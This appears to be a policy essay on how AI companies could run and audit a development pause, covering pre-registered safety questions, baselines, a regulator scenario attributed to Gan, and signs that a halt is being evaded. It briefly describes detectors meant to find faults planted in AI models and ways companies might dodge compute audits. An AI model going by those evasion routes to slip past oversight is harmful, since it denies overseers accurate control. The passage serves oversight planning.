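Clinical trials offer a good model for deciding when to stop and restart. Before a large trial begins, its researchers write down the main outcome they will measure and how strong the evidence must be for them to stop early. An independent committee usually examines the results along the way. The rules need to be strict because each extra check gives a useless drug another chance to appear to work. If researchers test such a drug five times at the usual 5% level as the data come in, it has about a 14% chance of appearing to work at least once.

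AI companies could fool themselves in the same way. The test in this example wrongly clears 20% of failing methods. If a company ran five independent versions and reported only the best result, it would clear failing methods 67% of the time. The companies should therefore write down each question, its test and the result that would count as an answer before 1 January. The questions should be specific enough to answer, such as "Do the detectors we tuned on last year's model find at least nine in ten of the faults that another team plants in this year's?" A question like "Are our models safe?" is too vague to be useful.

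They also need a baseline. If the detectors find 85% of planted faults in June, six months of work may have improved them, or they may already have found 85% in December. A company that wants credit for moving chips and staff to safety should also record how many of each it had assigned to safety before.

Each question needs people whose main job is to answer it. Staff without other assignments will reasonably go back to what they know, which at a frontier company is mostly capability research. Anthropic has reassigned more than 100 employees, which provides the staff time, but outsiders would learn more from a list of what those employees are trying to find out.

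Much research improves both safety and capability. This problem is difficult, but giving outsiders access solves part of it. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies publish the results and most of the code from the compute they reserve for safety. If a company used this compute to make its models more powerful, its competitors would then benefit too. The group would start with 5% of compute and raise the share to perhaps 25% once the rules worked. Full publication might discourage companies from running safety experiments on their best systems, so auditors with access much like an employee's would approve exceptions.

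Finally, the restart condition has to depend on the answers. In this example, the companies would restart in July after a clear result and wait after an alarm, with outsiders judging which had occurred. The companies should also decide in advance what to do if safety research goes too slowly, because a promise about safety can conflict with a promise to restart on a set date.

In Gan's scenario, a regulator promises to keep the monthly danger below a ceiling and to delay no stage of development by more than a year. The final model, without protection, is about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers have to halve the danger 5.8 times. This takes at least 17 months, even if they devote all compute to safety. Developers have 30 months, 18 for normal development and 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep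 both promises. Unless the regulator has said which promise it would break, commercial pressure will probably determine the choice.

### Signs that a halt is failing

One sign is that the work has moved elsewhere. Google may hire the people who used to run the largest training runs, but the companies can also shift work without losing anyone. The AI Futures Project worries that during a pause the companies might prepare large amounts of training data for later, or have an outside firm produce and grade a model's attempts at tasks and send back the results. They might also split one large run into several that each fall below the limit. An auditor who counts only large runs would miss all of this, so auditors should look at what the freed chips and staff are doing. If capability research is using more of both in March than it did in December, the companies have mostly rearranged their work.

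Another is that the restart depends on the date alone. Anthropic's present delay also depends on its progress on safety, but Anthropic alone judges whether that progress is enough, and outsiders can't tell what result would make it wait. A simple check is to ask the company, a month before the restart date, which findings would make it postpone, because if it can't name one, it has already decided to go ahead.

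The last sign is that nobody can say what the halt found. Someone should be able to answer each question on the list, even if several of the answers are "we still don't know", which can be useful because it may be a reason to wait or to design a better test. "We made good progress on alignment" isn't enough, since a company could have written that in December, before the halt. If the companies have lost the list or never wrote one, they will still have to guess in July, after a six-month delay.
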